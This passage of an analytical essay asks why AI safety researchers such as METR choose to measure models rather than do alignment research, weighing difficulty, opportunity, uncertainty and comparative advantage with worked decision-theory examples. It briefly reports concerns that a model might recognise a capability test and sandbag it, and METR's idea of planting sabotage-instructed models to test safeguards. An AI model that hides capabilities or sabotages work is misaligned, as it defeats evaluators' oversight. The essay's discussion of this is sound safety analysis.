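Some tests may be useless to everyone. Barnes told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that a model that reasons at length before it answers might recognize a dangerous-capability test and deliberately do a mediocre job. If testers can't read its reasoning, they can't tell from the score whether the model is weak or hiding a dangerous capability. She didn't think this was likely with the models of the time, but she pointed out that testers who couldn't read the reasoning would be relying on their prior belief that it wasn't happening.

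Evidence can also be hard to interpret even when no model is hiding anything. In its autumn 2026 study of Anthropic, METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic removed before publication had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were significantly uncertain. METR already had unusually close access, so more testing wouldn't necessarily have resolved the uncertainty.

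The difficulty of alignment is harder to measure than research speed. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. If so, people who measure models to learn how hard alignment is may learn very little until it is nearly too late to use the answer.

The theorem shows only that learning is a good bet beforehand, so a true result can still lead to a worse choice. In an example from Pettigrew, a person thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8 to her, while going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, or 7 on average, so she plans to stay in. Then she learns that it isn't raining. Going out is now worth 10 on average, so she goes, but it turns out to be windy and she gets 6 instead of 8. In the same way, a developer could learn, correctly, that its model can't copy itself,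 then release it and run into a danger nobody had tested for.

The calculation also assumes that whoever learns the result can act on it, but evaluators have no power to pause anything. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal published by GovAI, would have a developer pause certain research and development when its model fails a set of evaluations. Other developers would be told about the failure and pause related work. Without some arrangement of this kind, a company may carry on despite the result, and if every developer did so, even accurate tests would prevent no disasters.

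Who should want the test also depends on who acts on the result. Suppose an outsider can't choose a pause herself, and companies will continue unless a perfect test shows danger. If she thinks the probability of danger is *p*, her expected loss is 10*p* without the test and 3*p* with it. The test is now worth 7*p* to her, which is 0.7 at a 10% probability of danger and 6.65 at 95%. If companies respond to only half of the alarms, these values are halved, but a pessimist still has the most to gain. She wants the test because the result could persuade the companies, even if she learns nothing from it herself.

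An evaluator may therefore measure because she is uncertain and wants to learn, or because she is deeply pessimistic and wants to persuade others. If she wants to learn, she should be interested in reassuring results, and she can often use confidential ones. Persuading others requires publicity, and alarming results serve that purpose better.

METR published reassuring findings as well as unwelcome ones in its review of Anthropic's risk report, which is modest evidence that it measures to find out what is true. The evidence is modest because an evaluator who wants people to believe her future warnings also has to report good news honestly.

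### Doing what others can't do as well

A fourth explanation is comparative advantage, which means being able to do one kind of work while giving up less of another kind than other people would.

Suppose Clara could produce 10 units of useful alignment research in a year or 10 units of useful testing, while David could produce 2 units of alignment research or 6 of testing. If Clara does alignment and David does testing, they produce 10 units of alignment research and 6 of testing. If they swap, they produce 2 units of alignment research and 10 of testing. Clara is better than David at both jobs, but he should usually do the testing because he gives up so little alignment research. They could make these choices while agreeing about how hard alignment is, so the choices aren't evidence that David is more pessimistic than Clara.

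Comparative advantage overlaps with opportunity, because work that suits the people available is one kind of opportunity. But it implies different behavior from the other kinds. A group with a comparative advantage in testing should keep testing when the field becomes crowded or money gets scarce, as long as others would give up more to do the same work. It should also hand over any part of the work that others can do while giving up less.

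80,000 Hours asked Barnes about METR's comparative advantage. Besides its freedom from a product schedule, she mentioned that a small group can change direction quickly, and that companies can work with it less formally than with a government, where more people have to approve everything. METR could also try things that large companies would find awkward. For example, it was considering secretly replacing the models its staff used with ones told to sabotage their work, to test its safeguards. Its main weakness was that it had far fewer technical staff than a large company.

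Barnes also said that METR was developing prototypes of oversight arrangements rather than really serving as the companies' auditor. It had imagined that somebody else, perhaps the government institutes or more specialized testing firms, would run the formal version, and she encouraged others to take this on. A group following its comparative advantage would divide the work this way, whereas one that mainly followed demand would have wanted to keep a growing business for itself. However, METR was short of technical staff, so it may have had little choice.

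This explanation accounts better for why people stay in measurement than for why they started. After three years of designing tests, an engineer has probably become much better at it, while her knowledge of alignment research has gone out of date. She may then have good reason to stay even if her original reason has disappeared.

### Evidence that would separate them better

The four explanations do predict different things about private reasoning and about what should make a group change course:

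| Explanation | What an early strategy paper would argue | What should lead the group to stop or change |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Alignment research will probably come too late | Alignment research starts to look fast enough |
| Opportunity | Measurement is neglected, feasible and fundable | Another neglected project becomes easier to do or fund |
| Uncertainty | Nobody knows how hard alignment is, and some results would change what people should do | The evidence becomes clear in either direction |
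| Comparative advantage | This team gives up less than others would by testing | Others can take over the tests at less cost |

A dated strategy paper written for colleagues before the first large grant would be much better evidence than an interview given years later. The founder would have had less reason to please donors and could not have fitted her story to later events. Probabilities would make the paper more useful still. Manski recommended that economists ask people for their expectations as percentages instead of inferring them from their choices. By 2004, surveys had done this for events such as losing a job or becoming a victim of crime. He also suggested letting people who are unsure give a range, which would suit estimates as rough as Christiano's.

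It would be most useful to know how likely an evaluator thinks researchers are to solve alignment in time, and how likely she thinks they would be if she joined them instead. If her first estimate is low, she is pessimistic about alignment. If both are high and nearly equal, she may have thought that alignment research could do without her.

Knowing which grants organizations turned down would also help, if outsiders could see the terms. Donors' records of declined offers would give a fairer picture than the refusals that organizations choose to publicize.

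Conditions for changing course would be especially useful for testing sincerity. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Barnes for 80,000 Hours, suggested a way to notice when a stated reason isn't the real one. People say some fact forces them to act, but they show little interest in checking or changing it, and they carry on when it stops being true. He and Barnes had been discussing the scientists who built the first atomic bomb. Many had joined because they feared that Nazi Germany would get one first, but only a very few, including Joseph Rotblat, left when that danger disappeared.

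An evaluator could protect herself from the same suspicion by writing down what she would do if she got a particular result by a particular date. In 2023, Anthropic described what it would do in each scenario, including sounding the alarm in a pessimistic one, but it didn't name the results that would show which scenario it was in. If a group doesn't name those results, it can always decide that the evidence isn't clear yet.

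The clearest comparison would come from people who chose between measurement and alignment when both were equally well funded. Such cases are hard to find because jobs at AI companies often come with shares. In 2025 METR paid roughly the same cash as AI companies but couldn't offer their shares, so someone who chose METR over a company's alignment team might have given up a great deal of money. Her choice would show that she cared about something besides money, but not why she preferred measurement, since a person who joined a nonprofit alignment group would have made the same sacrifice.

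A better case would be a researcher with offers from METR and a nonprofit alignment group at the same salary. She would also need to have done both kinds of work well, since otherwise she might choose measurement because she was better at it. If she then chose measurement, having written beforehand that she expected alignment research to come too late, an outsider would have good reason to treat her choice as a judgment about alignment.
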